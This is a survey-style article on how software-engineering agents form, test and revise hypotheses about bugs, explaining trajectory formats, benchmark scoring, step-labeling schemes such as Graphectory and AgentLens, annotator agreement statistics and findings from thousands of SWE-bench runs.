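# How software-engineering agents form and revise hypotheses: what studies of their trajectories show

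## Agents, trajectories and the difference between revising and retrying

A software-engineering agent is a language model that works on code in a loop. It chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again, until it submits a change or reaches a limit. People use these agents to fix bugs, write tests and set up projects. Every run leaves a written record, which researchers study to learn how an agent forms a hypothesis about the cause of a bug and what happens to that hypothesis when a test fails.

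An agent's hypothesis is its working claim about the cause of the problem. A revision is a change in the hypothesis in response to evidence. A retry is another attempt under the same hypothesis, either identical to the last or slightly varied. The two can look alike at a glance because both may consist of a failed test followed by another edit.

### The loop and the scaffold

At the start of a run, the model receives a task, such as the text of a bug report. It writes a short passage of reasoning, which researchers call a thought, and a command. A program runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads at the next step. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system of the same name that works this way, with one thought and one command per step. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) centres its definition of command-line agents on the same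 cycle. The agent sends commands and receives text, and the environment keeps its state between steps, so an edit made at step 12 is still in the file at step 30.

The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its prompt, tools and memory. Scaffolds differ a good deal. SWE-agent has search commands that return at most 50 results, a viewer that shows up to 100 lines of a file at a time, and an editor that discards a change if an automatic check finds certain errors in it. Terminus 2, the reference scaffold for the benchmark Terminal-Bench, offers only a terminal session. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Terminus 2 prompts the model to fill in a form at every step, with fields for an analysis, a plan, the commands to run and whether the task is complete. Because the form has a field for plans, a Terminus 2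 record will contain them whichever model is used.

SWE-agent keeps the model's input short by reducing every result older than the last five to a single line. In tests with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks, it solved 18.0% this way, against 15.0% when the model saw the full history. The trimming matters for studying hypotheses because a test output that counted against a suspected cause at step 10 may be gone from the model's input by step 20, leaving only the thoughts and commands around it.

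The same experiments show how much the scaffold affects the outcome. GPT-4 Turbo with only a standard command line solved 11.0% of those 300 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on the same set ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with the best one. Current models score far higher, but the scaffold still matters, and Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* notes that results on that benchmark refer to a model and a scaffold together for this reason. A habit seen in the records, such as rerunning a failed command, is likewise a property of the combination and not of the model alone.

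### The trajectory

The record of one run is a trajectory. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define it as a sequence of triples:

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

Here tᵢ is the thought at step i, aᵢ is the action (an edit, a search, a test run) and rᵢ is the result, such as compiler output or an error log. The trajectory has n steps, and scaffolds usually cap this number. Of the agents in the study, RepairAgent stops at 40 steps and OpenHands at 100. Newer tasks run longer, and the axis on Terminal-Bench 3.0's chart of steps per run reaches 1,250. That chart also shows that Claude Fable 5 generated more text and took fewer actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, at nearly the same pass rate, so their step counts are not quite comparable.

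The triple does not include the hypothesis, so researchers have to infer it from a thought that names a cause or from the place where the agent edits. If hᵢ is the hypothesis inferred at step i, a revision occurs when hᵢ₊₁ differs from hᵢ because of a result, usually rᵢ. A retry occurs when the agent makes another attempt and hᵢ₊₁ is the same as hᵢ. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they infer hᵢ. Labeling the visible steps is a separate problem with its own literature.

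### What the benchmarks ask, and how they score it

Many of the trajectories researchers study come from SWE-bench or one of its offshoots. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent receives the text of the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks. To choose them, 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three people reviewing each task.

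Two sets of tests then determine the score, and the agent's patch has to pass both. The first set contains tests that fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The second contains tests that pass both before and after the fix, to catch damage to the rest of the program. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, which describes a harder successor to the benchmark, defines the resolve rate as the percentage of tasks on which the agent's patch passes both sets. The reference answer, known as the gold patch, is the fix that the project's developers accepted.

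The agent never sees the scoring tests. Any failed test in a trajectory either already existed in the project or was written by the agent, perhaps as a script to make the reported bug appear (a step researchers call reproduction). The agent therefore creates some of the evidence it can use to revise a hypothesis, and the quality of that evidence depends on how well it writes the tests.

SWE-bench Verified has also become less reliable. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so many valid fixes fail. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the task text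 for some tasks, evidently from training. On one task, GPT-5.2 referred in its reasoning to a parameter from a later release of the project, which the hidden tests required but the bug report did not explicitly request. An agent can therefore fail a task despite a correct diagnosis, or make a correct first edit without diagnosing anything. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

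Terminal-Bench covers more kinds of work, including system administration, security and data science. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, that version had 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The agent chooses its own steps, gets one attempt and passes only if every test succeeds. The maintainers now revise the benchmark continuously. Version 3.0 moved the grading program to a separate container, out of the agent's reach, and version 4.0 dropped 8 of the previous 74 tasks and set a flat limit of eight hours per run. Many of the tasks involve no bug, and the reference solution shows one way of doing the job. There is therefore often no single faulty line to check an agent's diagnosis against, as there is more often with a gold patch.

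### Debugging as hypothesis testing

The idea of debugging by proposing causes and testing them is much older than language models. The usual source is Zeller's *Scientific Debugging*, a chapter of the textbook *Why Programs Fail*. The programmer observes a failure and forms a hypothesis about its cause that fits the observations so far. The programmer then uses the hypothesis to predict the result of an experiment, and runs it. The programmer refines the hypothesis if the prediction holds and looks for another if it fails, until there is nothing left to refine. Zeller calls the final hypothesis a diagnosis, and says it should explain the earlier observations and predict new ones, such as the failure disappearing after a certain fix.

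Zeller's example is a small program that should sort the numbers 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. One hypothesis is that the data are correct until the sorting routine begins. If so, the routine should receive two numbers, but a debugger shows that it receives three, the last of them a zero, so the hypothesis is rejected. The next hypothesis is that the wrong count causes the failure. To test it, Zeller stops the program as the routine begins, changes the count from 3 to 2 by hand and lets the program continue. The output is now correct. Zeller changes the line that passes the wrong count only after this test. Running the repaired program is the last experiment, and it shows that the failure occurs with the old line but not with the new one.

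Zeller advises programmers to keep a logbook of the hypothesis, prediction, experiment, observation and conclusion for each round of debugging. In an agent's trajectory, the scaffold always records the action, which corresponds to the experiment, and the result, which corresponds to the observation. The trajectory includes a hypothesis, prediction or conclusion only if the model writes one in a thought.

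*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) presents AutoSD, a tool that prompts a language model for a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment. AutoSD runs the experiment in a debugger or by executing modified code, then has the model judge the hypothesis rejected, supported or undecided. The paper contrasts this with an older family of repair programs that generate variants of the faulty code and try them one by one until a test passes. Those programs often work, but they only retry, without any hypothesis about the cause of the fault. A general-purpose agent in a scaffold such as SWE-agent could behave in either way, because the scaffold prompts for a thought without specifying what it should contain.

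A missing hypothesis is not always a fault. Zeller accepts that simple problems need only simple treatment, and suggests about ten minutes of informal debugging before turning to the full method. An agent that reads a one-line bug report, sees the typing error and corrects it does not need to record a hypothesis first.

### One failed test, four continuations

An invented bug illustrates the distinction. A shop in New York has a program that prints monthly sales reports. A user complains that an order from 23:30 on 31 March is missing from the March report. The relevant files are `loader.py`, which reads the orders and their times, and `report.py`, which selects the orders that fall within the month.

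The agent writes a script that creates such an order and prints the March report. The order is missing, so the script reproduces the bug. After reading `report.py`, the agent states the hypothesis that the upper limit of the month falls too early and cuts off the last day. It changes the limit to midnight at the end of 31 March and runs the script again, but the order is still missing.

The true cause lies elsewhere. `loader.py` converts every time to Coordinated Universal Time, which is four hours ahead of New York in late March, so the program stores the order as 03:30 on 1 April. The agent does not know this yet. It could go on in any of four ways:

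| What the agent does next | Stated cause | Edited location | Content of the edit | Choice of test | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the same script again | Upper limit too early | None | None | Same script | Identical retry |
| Moves the limit a few minutes later | Upper limit too early | Same lines of `report.py` | Another value for the limit | Same script | Varied retry |
| Adds an order from noon on 31 March and prints the report | Upper limit too early, now in doubt | None yet | None yet | New, chosen to separate two causes | Discriminating test |
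| Opens `loader.py` and changes the time conversion | Conversion moves the order into April | `loader.py` | Keeps New York time | Same script | Revision |

The noon order is a discriminating test, meaning one whose outcome depends on which of two hypotheses is true. The order would be missing if the limit cut off the last day, but it would appear if something pushed late-evening orders into April, because noon in New York is only 16:00 in universal time. It does appear. Running this test is neither a retry nor, on its own, a revision, because the agent has not yet changed its hypothesis. If the agent now turns to `loader.py`, the test and that step together make a well-founded revision, but if it goes back to adjusting the limit, it has ignored the test's result.

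An agent could also go to `loader.py` straight after the failed script. That still counts as a revision, since a result prompted it, but the evidence for it is weak. The failed script showed only that the edit had not helped, so the same move could have led the agent away from a correct cause.

No single column of the table is enough to classify a response. An agent can reword its stated cause without changing the claim, as when "the limit is too early" becomes "there is an off-by-one error at the end of the month". It can edit a new file while still acting on the old hypothesis, or change its mind about the cause and keep editing the same ten lines. Tests sometimes fail because the environment is faulty, so an agent that blames the environment and reruns the script to check is testing a different hypothesis. A passing test is not enough to classify the response either. If the agent moved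 the limit a day later, the script would pass because 03:30 on 1 April would fall inside the month, but the March report would then also include sales from 1 April, and the diagnosis would still be wrong.

Whether a change counts as a revision or a retry also depends on how specifically the hypothesis is recorded. If the agent first blames the value of the limit and then the comparison that uses it, someone who records the hypothesis as "the fault is in the month filter" will count a retry, while someone who records it line by line will count a revision. Neither is mistaken, but their totals will differ, and comparisons between studies have to account for this.

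### When keeping the hypothesis is right

When a test fails after an edit, the diagnosis may still be correct. The prediction that the test would pass assumed that the diagnosis was correct, that the edit implemented the fix properly, and that the test measured the right thing in a working environment. The failure shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one.

Suppose the agent had blamed the time conversion from the start and tried to undo it in `loader.py`, but added four hours instead of subtracting them. The stored time becomes 07:30 on 1 April and the order is still missing. The agent should keep its hypothesis and correct the sign. Moving on to `report.py` would be a bad revision. Yet the record of the right response looks much like the varied retry in the table, with the same stated cause, the same file and a small change to the edit. A researcher can tell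 them apart by checking whether the agent looked at something informative, such as the stored time, before it edited again. Knowing the true cause can also help. The agent could not know it, but a researcher can often work it out from the gold patch.

So how often an agent revises its diagnosis doesn't by itself show how good the agent is. A better sign would be that it revises the diagnosis when the evidence goes against it, and keeps it when the evidence goes against only the edit.

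That pattern would also be relevant to whether such agents plan. To pick the noon order as a test, an agent has to choose an action for what its result would reveal, then use that result to decide what to do next. This comes close to what some writers on AI risk call agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans toward an objective using a model of the world. But an agent could also have learned from many examples of debugging to open a new file after two failed edits, and that habit would leave some of the same traces. It is not yet clear whether agents revise their hypotheses when the evidence warrants it, or whether planning is the best explanation when they do.

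## How researchers label the steps of a trajectory

To compare many runs, researchers usually replace the text of each step with a label from a short list, such as "search", "edit" or "test". A run of 60 steps becomes a string of 60 labels, and a program can count the labels or compare the string with others. Nearly all of these labels describe what the agent did, not its hypothesis about the bug's cause. Labeling schemes differ mainly in how much of the surrounding run they take into account.

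### Sorting actions by kind

In an early scheme published with SWE-agent in 2024, Yang and colleagues sorted the agent's recurring patterns of action into reproduction, localization, editing and submission. Such sorting is easier when a tool has a single purpose, as several of SWE-agent's do. For example, `search_dir` looks for text in a folder, and `edit` replaces lines in the open file. But the agent can also run ordinary Linux commands, and a command such as `python` shows only that some program ran.

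Bouzenia and Pradel needed labels that would fit three agents with different tools. They settled on eight categories:

- explore: list, navigate and read files
- locate: identify the specific code relevant to the bug
- search: use a search tool to find names or patterns
- reproduce: create a test that confirms the bug
- generate fix: propose or write a change meant to resolve it
- run tests: execute tests to check the fix, or to check the tests themselves
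- refactor: tidy, reformat or comment the code
- explain: describe the problem or the fix in words

The researchers first matched known tools to categories automatically, then inspected the remaining actions by hand. One author did the initial labeling, and several discussed the unclear cases. The study excludes the roughly 8.3% of actions that fit no category, including some that AutoCodeRover's model suggested but its scaffold could not parse.

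Bouzenia and Pradel also labeled about 14,000 pairs of neighboring parts of a run. The labels describe how a thought relates to the action after it, how one thought or action relates to the next, and how a result relates to the thought and action that follow. For example, a thought that continues logically from a test result is a "follow-up", while one that takes a failed test as a sign that the bug is gone is a "misinterpretation". This part of the scheme comes closest to tracking hypotheses because it requires someone to read the agent's reasoning. But it covers only consecutive steps, so it would miss a test result that changes the agent's diagnosis five steps later.

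### The phase-labeling algorithm of Graphectory

The same command can serve different purposes at different points in a run. Running a test before any edit helps to find the fault, and running it afterwards checks the repair. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, account for this when they label actions. Their program, Graphectory, turns each run into a graph with one point for each distinct action and arrows for the order of steps. It labels each action as localization (L), patching (P), validation (V) or, if none of these fits, general. The graph leaves out thoughts because the team found them too hard to tell apart.

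To write the rules, two of the authors and OpenAI's GPT-5 separately decided which phases each kind of action could belong to. The two authors then settled any disagreements by discussion. The resulting algorithm works as follows:

1. Split any combined command into its parts.
2. If the action can belong to only one phase, assign that phase. The command that submits the patch, for instance, is always general.
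3. Otherwise, check whether the action concerns a test file, and whether the agent has already patched anything.
4. If the action creates or changes a file, label it P unless the file is a test. For a test file, use L before the first patch and V after it.
5. If the action searches or displays files, with a command such as `grep` or `cat`, label it V if it concerns a test file and a patch already exists. Otherwise use L.
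6. If the action runs Python or the test program pytest, use L before the first patch and V after it.
7. Label anything left over as general.

A second procedure drops the general steps and replaces each run of identical letters with one letter and a count, so LLLPP becomes L₃P₂.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with django-10973, a SWE-bench Verified task from the web framework Django. SWE-agent, running the model Devstral-Small, solved it in 15 steps. Applying the rules to their description of the run gives these labels:

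| Steps | What the agent did | Test file? | Earlier patch? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Narrowed the search to `client.py` | No | No | L |
| 5 | Wrote a test to reproduce the problem | Yes | No | L |
| 6–8 | Edited several places in `client.py` | No | From step 7 | P |
| 9–10 | Tried the same edit twice, failing both times | No | Yes | P |
| 11 | Viewed `client.py` again | No | Yes | L |
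| 12 | Edited a different block of `client.py` | No | Yes | P |
| 13 | Ran the test from step 5 | Yes | Yes | V |
| 14–15 | Submitted the patch | – | – | General |

That makes five Ls, five Ps and then one each of L, P and V, or L₅P₅LPV, which is the string the paper gives for its graph of the run. The string covers only 13 of the 15 steps because the last two are general. The graph also has 13 points, but that is because step 10 repeats step 9 exactly and step 11 returns to an earlier view, so neither adds a new action.

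The string leaves out some details that matter for diagnosis. The agent wrote its test at step 5 but first ran it at step 13, after the last edit, so it never saw the test fail on the old code. A reader could easily take the L at step 5 to mean that the agent had reproduced the problem. The two failed edits also have the same letter as the edits that worked.

The rule about earlier patches suits runs that go straight from diagnosis to repair better than runs in which the first diagnosis is wrong. In the invented bug from the previous section, an order from late on 31 March is missing from the March report, and the agent edits `report.py` before testing an order from noon. Graphectory would label that test as validation, although its purpose is to find the cause. Adding a line to `loader.py` to print the stored time would count as a patch. The published definitions also give each distinct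 action one phase, so it is unclear how to label a script that the agent runs with the same command before and after the fix.

### Adding results and more context

Graphectory stores whether each action succeeded, but its strings omit this. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, put the result into the label itself. They use 13 symbols, which a program assigns by matching patterns in the command and its output:

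| Activity | What the symbols distinguish |
|---|---|
| Locating | Browsing a whole file, reading a chosen part, searching |
| Patching | Clean edit (P), syntax error (Ps), import error (Pi), another edit to a file already edited (Pr) |
| Validation | Run without error (Vp), failed test (Vf), runtime error (Ve), reproduction script (Vr) |
| Other | Setting up the environment (E), anything else (G) |

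Two SWE-agent runs on the task django-15863 show why this helps. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent solved the task in 37 actions, including one edit to the source code. With GPT-4, it took 36 actions, found the right file and then edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors. Graphectory labels both a clean edit and a syntax error as P, while the 13 symbols separate them.

But the result symbols depend on visible errors. The script for the missing order prints a report and ends without an error whether or not the order appears in the report. If the script's file name marks it as a reproduction script, every run gets the symbol Vr, before and after the repair. With another file name, a run could get Vp, for a passed validation, while the order is still missing.

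Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, relied more on context to label steps. Their labels are exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration, which covers bookkeeping and reasoning steps. The program tracks which files the agent has edited, so reading a test file can count as exploration before the first edit and as verification afterwards. They found that labeling all terminal commands alike put 70–80% of the steps in their reference graphs into one category.

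The choice of command still affects the label. Rereading an edited file with the scaffold's own file reader counts as verification, but displaying it with `cat` counts as exploration, because the rules label terminal commands like `cat` that way at any point in a run.

AgentLens also scores a run's coherence from the order of its labels. The score is the number of forward moves divided by the total number of forward moves and backtracks, leaving aside a penalty for blind retries. A move from verification to exploration counts as a backtrack. An agent that explores, edits and tests, then repeats all three, makes four forward moves and one backtrack, so it scores 0.8 instead of 1. But going back to the code after a failed test is often how a revision begins, so a lower score can mean that the agent responded properly to evidence against its first diagnosis.

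### Labeling by language model, and at scale

Rules like these need lists of known commands, whereas a language model can classify a step from its context. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KIMI-DEV*, used a version of Kimi K2 to label SWE-agent runs. (This team, mostly from Moonshot AI, is not the one that built SWE-agent.) The model receives one turn at a time (an action and the computer's output), along with the earlier turns and their labels. It outputs a digit from 1 to 5 for the five steps that SWE-agent's prompt recommends: finding the relevant code, reproducing the error, editing the source, rerunning the script and checking unusual cases.

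The team wanted to find the moment when an agent had finished its first fix but had not yet tested it, so that they could evaluate the code at that point and measure how much the later steps improved it. The labels suit that purpose, but they are coarse for studying hypotheses. The instructions allow only five labels, so a turn spent repairing a broken environment has to go under one of them. The paper also describes agents going back from step 4 to step 3 when the script still shows an error, a return that could be either a revision or a retry.

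Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, went back to fixed rules to cover 143,209 runs from 125 configurations, each a combination of model, scaffold and settings. Their parser, a program that breaks commands into recognizable parts, sorts each tool call into one of ten primary operations, such as searching, reading a file, changing a file or running a formal test. It also records the role of the file, how the agent read it, and the mutation type (whether a change created, edited or deleted something). The parser does not use the agent's reasoning.

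One of their measures counts a repeated failure when two consecutive actions fail and have the same operations, command and file paths. If command A fails twice, then B fails, then A succeeds and then A fails again, the count is one. If an agent runs a failing test, changes a number in the code and sees the test fail again, the count doesn't increase, because the edit comes between the two failures. The measure can therefore find many identical retries but will miss most varied ones.

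The parser's definition of a formal test is also narrow, covering only tests run through a recognized testing framework. If an agent checks its last edit with its own script and then submits, Badertdinov and Golubev's measure counts the run as ending without verification.

### How reliable the labels are

When several people label the same steps, some of their agreement comes from chance. If nearly every step is a search, two people who label at random but use "search" nearly all the time will still agree on most steps. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

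κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share expected if they assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two annotators, based on the agreement between all possible pairs.

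For AgentLens, five software engineers and two language models each labeled the same 200 steps. Sahoo and colleagues report 96.0% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.933. At least two thirds of the annotators agreed on 192 of the steps, labeling 108 as exploration, 55 as verification, 21 as orchestration and 8 as implementation. Random labels in those proportions would agree about 41% of the time (the sum of the four squared shares). Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.93, in line with the published value.

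Kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree. For the implementation label, it was only 0.713, although agreement was above 99%. The sample had so few implementation steps that annotators would agree on nearly every step if they never used the label. Chance agreement is therefore very high, so a few disagreements lower kappa considerably.

The figure of 0.933 applies to the seven annotators, not to the program that labels the runs. The program matched the annotators' consensus on 93.8% of the 192 steps. The precision and recall figures that Sahoo and colleagues report imply that it labeled 63 steps as verification, against 55 in the consensus, and missed only one of those 55. Counts of verification in AgentLens may therefore be slightly too high, although Sahoo and colleagues write that the program avoids overcounting verification because it tends to label steps as exploration where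 the annotators chose verification.

Badertdinov and Golubev used no human annotators for their check. They asked six language models to label 500 actions and took a label as the reference if at least five of the six chose it. The parser did well on some attributes and poorly on others:

| Attribute | Actions on which the models reached consensus | Parser's agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
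| Read mode | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Primary operation | 94.0% | 82.4% |
| Role of the file | 96.6% | 77.0% |
| Mutation type | 98.2% | 68.8% |

The models almost always agreed about mutation type, so the 68.8% probably reflects errors by the parser more than an unclear category, though the models may all be making the same mistake. Badertdinov and Golubev also drew the sample from 17 groups of actions to include enough rare and ambiguous commands, so the parser may do better on an ordinary run.

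The parser matched the consensus on all four attributes in 77.5% of cases, which is higher than its rate for mutation type alone, so the two percentages must refer to different sets of actions. Badertdinov and Golubev treat measures that depend heavily on file paths or mutation types as rough indicators. Their audit covered individual actions, so it did not test the count of repeated failures.

### What "edit, test, edit" leaves out

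Even a perfectly reliable label for "edit" does not show why the agent made the edit. Four possible versions of the missing-order run illustrate the problem. In each one the agent makes an edit, runs its reproduction script, sees that the order is still missing and makes another edit:

| First edit | Second edit | Response | Graphectory | 13 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the month's upper limit in `report.py` | Moves the limit a little further | Varied retry, wrong cause | PVP | P Vr Pr |
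| Moves the month's upper limit in `report.py` | Changes the time conversion in `loader.py` | Revision | PVP | P Vr P |
| Moves the month's upper limit in `report.py` | Changes how `report.py` treats unpaid orders | Revision, but to another wrong cause | PVP | P Vr Pr |
| Adds four hours to the time in `loader.py` | Subtracts four hours instead | Varied retry, right cause | PVP | P Vr Pr |

The Graphectory string is the same for all four runs. Bouzenia and Pradel's categories would also give all four the same sequence: generate fix, run tests, generate fix. The 13 symbols distinguish the second run only because the agent moved to a new file. The third run is also a revision, but its string is the same as those of the two retries.

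More reading between the edits would not resolve the ambiguity, because the sequence is PVLP whether the agent opens `loader.py` before changing it or rereads `report.py` before moving the limit again. Liu and colleagues try to interpret such returns to localization by checking whether the last patching action succeeded. They treat the return as an attempt to localize better if that action failed, and assume the agent is probably looking for suitable tests if it succeeded.

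By that rule, step 11 of the django-10973 run is an attempt at better localization, because the edit at step 10 failed. But an edit can fail for reasons unrelated to the bug, and such a failure is not evidence against the agent's diagnosis. For example, the replacement command in SWE-agent's editor makes no change if the text to be replaced does not match the file exactly.

The most useful label to add would be the suspected cause that the agent states before each edit, because a revision is defined as a change in that cause. Bouzenia and Pradel's labels for pairs of thoughts are a step in this direction, but they do not record causes. In their example of a "divergence", an agent first wants to inspect where a function is used and then decides to suggest a fix. The agent's activity changes, but the cause it suspects could be the same throughout.

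Agents do not always state the cause they suspect, so researchers also need the exact lines and content of each edit. These details would distinguish the first run in the table from the third, where the agent stays in one file but changes a different part of the program. Researchers also need the test output and anything else the agent looked at before the second edit, because a change in the suspected cause counts as a revision only if evidence prompted it.

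The first and last runs would still look alike, because in both the agent keeps its stated cause and adjusts a value. To tell them apart, a researcher needs the gold patch or a sign that the agent had a reason for the adjustment, such as a printout of the stored time.

### Phases that the prompt prescribes

A common finding is that agents locate the fault, patch it and then validate the patch. The scaffolds' prompts include instructions to do this. SWE-agent's prompt, which Yang and colleagues reproduce in the Kimi-Dev paper, lists five suggested steps: find and read the relevant code, write and run a script that reproduces the error, edit the source, rerun the script to confirm the fix, and think about unusual cases. Liu and colleagues use these instructions as a standard, checking whether each run goes through localization, patching and validation in that order, though an agent may return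 to an earlier phase. The django-10973 run passes this check, but a run by DeepSeek-V3 on the same task fails it for lack of validation, although its patch was almost the same and also solved the task.

The five steps do not include what to do if the script still shows the error. The model's actions after a failed check in a SWE-agent run are therefore less prescribed than the overall order of phases, and are better evidence of how the model itself handles a wrong diagnosis.

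OpenHands gives more detailed instructions. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists its eight phases as reading, running, exploration, test creation, fix analysis, implementation, verification and final review. In the analysis phase, the prompt instructs the agent to "consider multiple approaches and select the most promising one" and, according to Liu and colleagues' summary, to state clearly what the problem is and how to fix it. So when an OpenHands agent names a cause just before its first edit, or compares two possible fixes, it may simply be following instructions. The order of phases, or a single stated hypothesis, is therefore limited evidence about planning.

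Ludwig and colleagues also created a version of the OpenHands prompt for runs without a working environment. It forbids the agent to run Python or write tests, and its five phases don't include reproduction or verification by running code. The runs they kept typically went through five phases that closely match the prompt, but the team had already discarded the 35% of original runs in which the model tried to execute code anyway.

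## Counts over thousands of runs: the order of work and whether it adapts to the task

Researchers have automatically labeled thousands of runs to study the order and length of agents' work and whether either changes on harder tasks. This matters for hypotheses because an agent that revises its diagnosis after a failed test should work differently when its first diagnosis is wrong.

### Three large collections of runs

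Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent and OpenHands with the same four models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral-Small and Claude Sonnet 4. This let them compare the two scaffolds while holding the model constant. Each of the eight combinations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once, for a total of 4,000 runs.

Mehtiyev and Assunção downloaded 9,374 runs that teams had submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The runs come from 19 agents, which use 8 scaffolds and 14 models in total. Nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks, so the agents that solved a task can be compared with those that failed it.

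The 143,209 runs that Badertdinov and Golubev analyzed come from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that draws its tasks from recent activity in public code repositories. They cover 860 Python tasks and 111 tasks in five languages. Most configurations attempted each task five times, which lets researchers tell a real difference between two agents from the ordinary variation between runs of the same agent.

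### The order of work

Most runs in the Graphectory study begin with localization, whichever scaffold and model produced them. SWE-agent usually settles into short cycles of patching and validation after one or two changes of phase, while OpenHands spends longer on localization. The average run has about eight phases, and the longest has 188. Solved runs almost always end in validation, but unsolved ones often end in localization or patching. The scaffolds' prompts prescribe much of this order, so runs that depart from it are more informative than runs that follow it.

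Liu and colleagues examine two such departures, which they call strategy changes: skipping from localization straight to validation, and returning to an earlier phase. Unsolved runs have more of them, but a high count doesn't always indicate a weak agent. The stronger combinations of scaffold and model, such as either scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4, also move between localization and validation more than the weaker ones do, apparently because they gather more context and run more checks.

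A SWE-agent run on the task sympy-19783 shows why. The model, DeepSeek-V3, edited the code to fix a syntax error, reread the code and reran its reproduction script. The bug was still there, so it edited again and eventually solved the task. Liu and colleagues treat the return to patching as a sign of inefficient reasoning, because the earlier edit was wrong. But an agent that skipped the test would not have returned to patching, and its patch would have been wrong.

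Other repetition is useless. In one run with Devstral-Small, SWE-agent issued 183 unsuccessful replacement commands on a single file until it reached its cost limit.

Mehtiyev and Assunção looked for habits that distinguish successful agents from unsuccessful ones. They calculated three measures for each of the 19 agents and correlated them with the share of tasks the agent solved:

| Habit | Correlation with share of tasks solved |
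|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on editing | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the whole run on validation | +0.50 |

One of the strongest agents, which used Claude Opus 4.5, made its first edit at step 9.4 on average. SWE-agent with the much older Claude 3 Opus typically started editing at once and solved 15.1% of the tasks. Two runs on the task astropy-13579 differed in the same way, though both took 32 steps. CodeSweep, a scaffold running the model Kimi K2, browsed the code first and went through several failed patches before it got a passing test. SWE-agent with GPT-4 edited at step 1 and then alternated between patches and runtime errors until the end.

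One agent is an exception to the pattern for validation. The scaffold Trae, running the model Doubao Seed Code, spent only 0.1% of its steps on validation but solved 78.5% of the tasks. An agent from the company Sonar, running Claude Opus 4.5, spent 39.3% of its steps on validation and solved 79.2%. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that Doubao writes correct patches without needing tests to guide it. Their program recognizes tests by matching patterns in commands, so it could also have missed some of this agent's checks.

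The correlations are large, but they come from 19 agents whose models differ greatly in ability. A stronger model may read more before editing and also write better patches, without the reading causing the better patches. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) cites an experiment in which prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing tests changed the solve rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. If that result holds more widely, getting a weak agent to test more would not bring its solve rate much closer to a strong agent's.

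Trajectories also make it hard to tell whether a habit comes from the model or the scaffold. Rombaut, who compared the source code of 13 scaffolds, criticizes earlier trajectory studies for giving different agents different models, which mixes the two effects. The leaderboard runs partly separate them. With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent and OpenHands averaged 18.2 and 20.0 validation actions per run, although OpenHands has a prompt 16 times as long. The amount of checking therefore seems to depend largely on the model. The scaffold has more effect on which tools an agent uses. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in a scaffold like SWE-agent, and 92.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

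Agents that solve nearly the same share of tasks can also work very differently. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of configurations on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. The configurations in each pair used the same scaffold with different models, and their solve rates were within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two measures, and 58 on at least three. To check that this was not random variation, they split the repeated runs of a single configuration into halves and found that the halves differed on three or more measures only 0.78% of the time.

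On the task ytmusicapi-909, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded in all five runs, but Opus 5 averaged 67.2 actions and Sol averaged 11.6. Opus 5 ran narrow searches and read small parts of files, while in one run Sol requested the first 800 lines of a file with a single command. A first edit at step 9 would come early in an Opus 5 run and near the end of a Sol run, so a warning based on the first ten steps may not transfer from the older agents to the newer ones.

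### Why failed runs are longer

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared successful and failed runs by SWE-agent, OpenHands and Prometheus, an agent that represents a code repository as a graph, on two sets of tasks, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. In all six comparisons, failed runs were longer on average, by 12.6% to 82.5%. OpenHands, for instance, averaged 54.1 steps on Verified when it succeeded and 98.6 when it failed. (The team counts thoughts, actions and results as separate steps, so the figures are higher than in studies that count the three together.) Failed runs also varied more in length. The team suggests that stopping some runs early could save computation.

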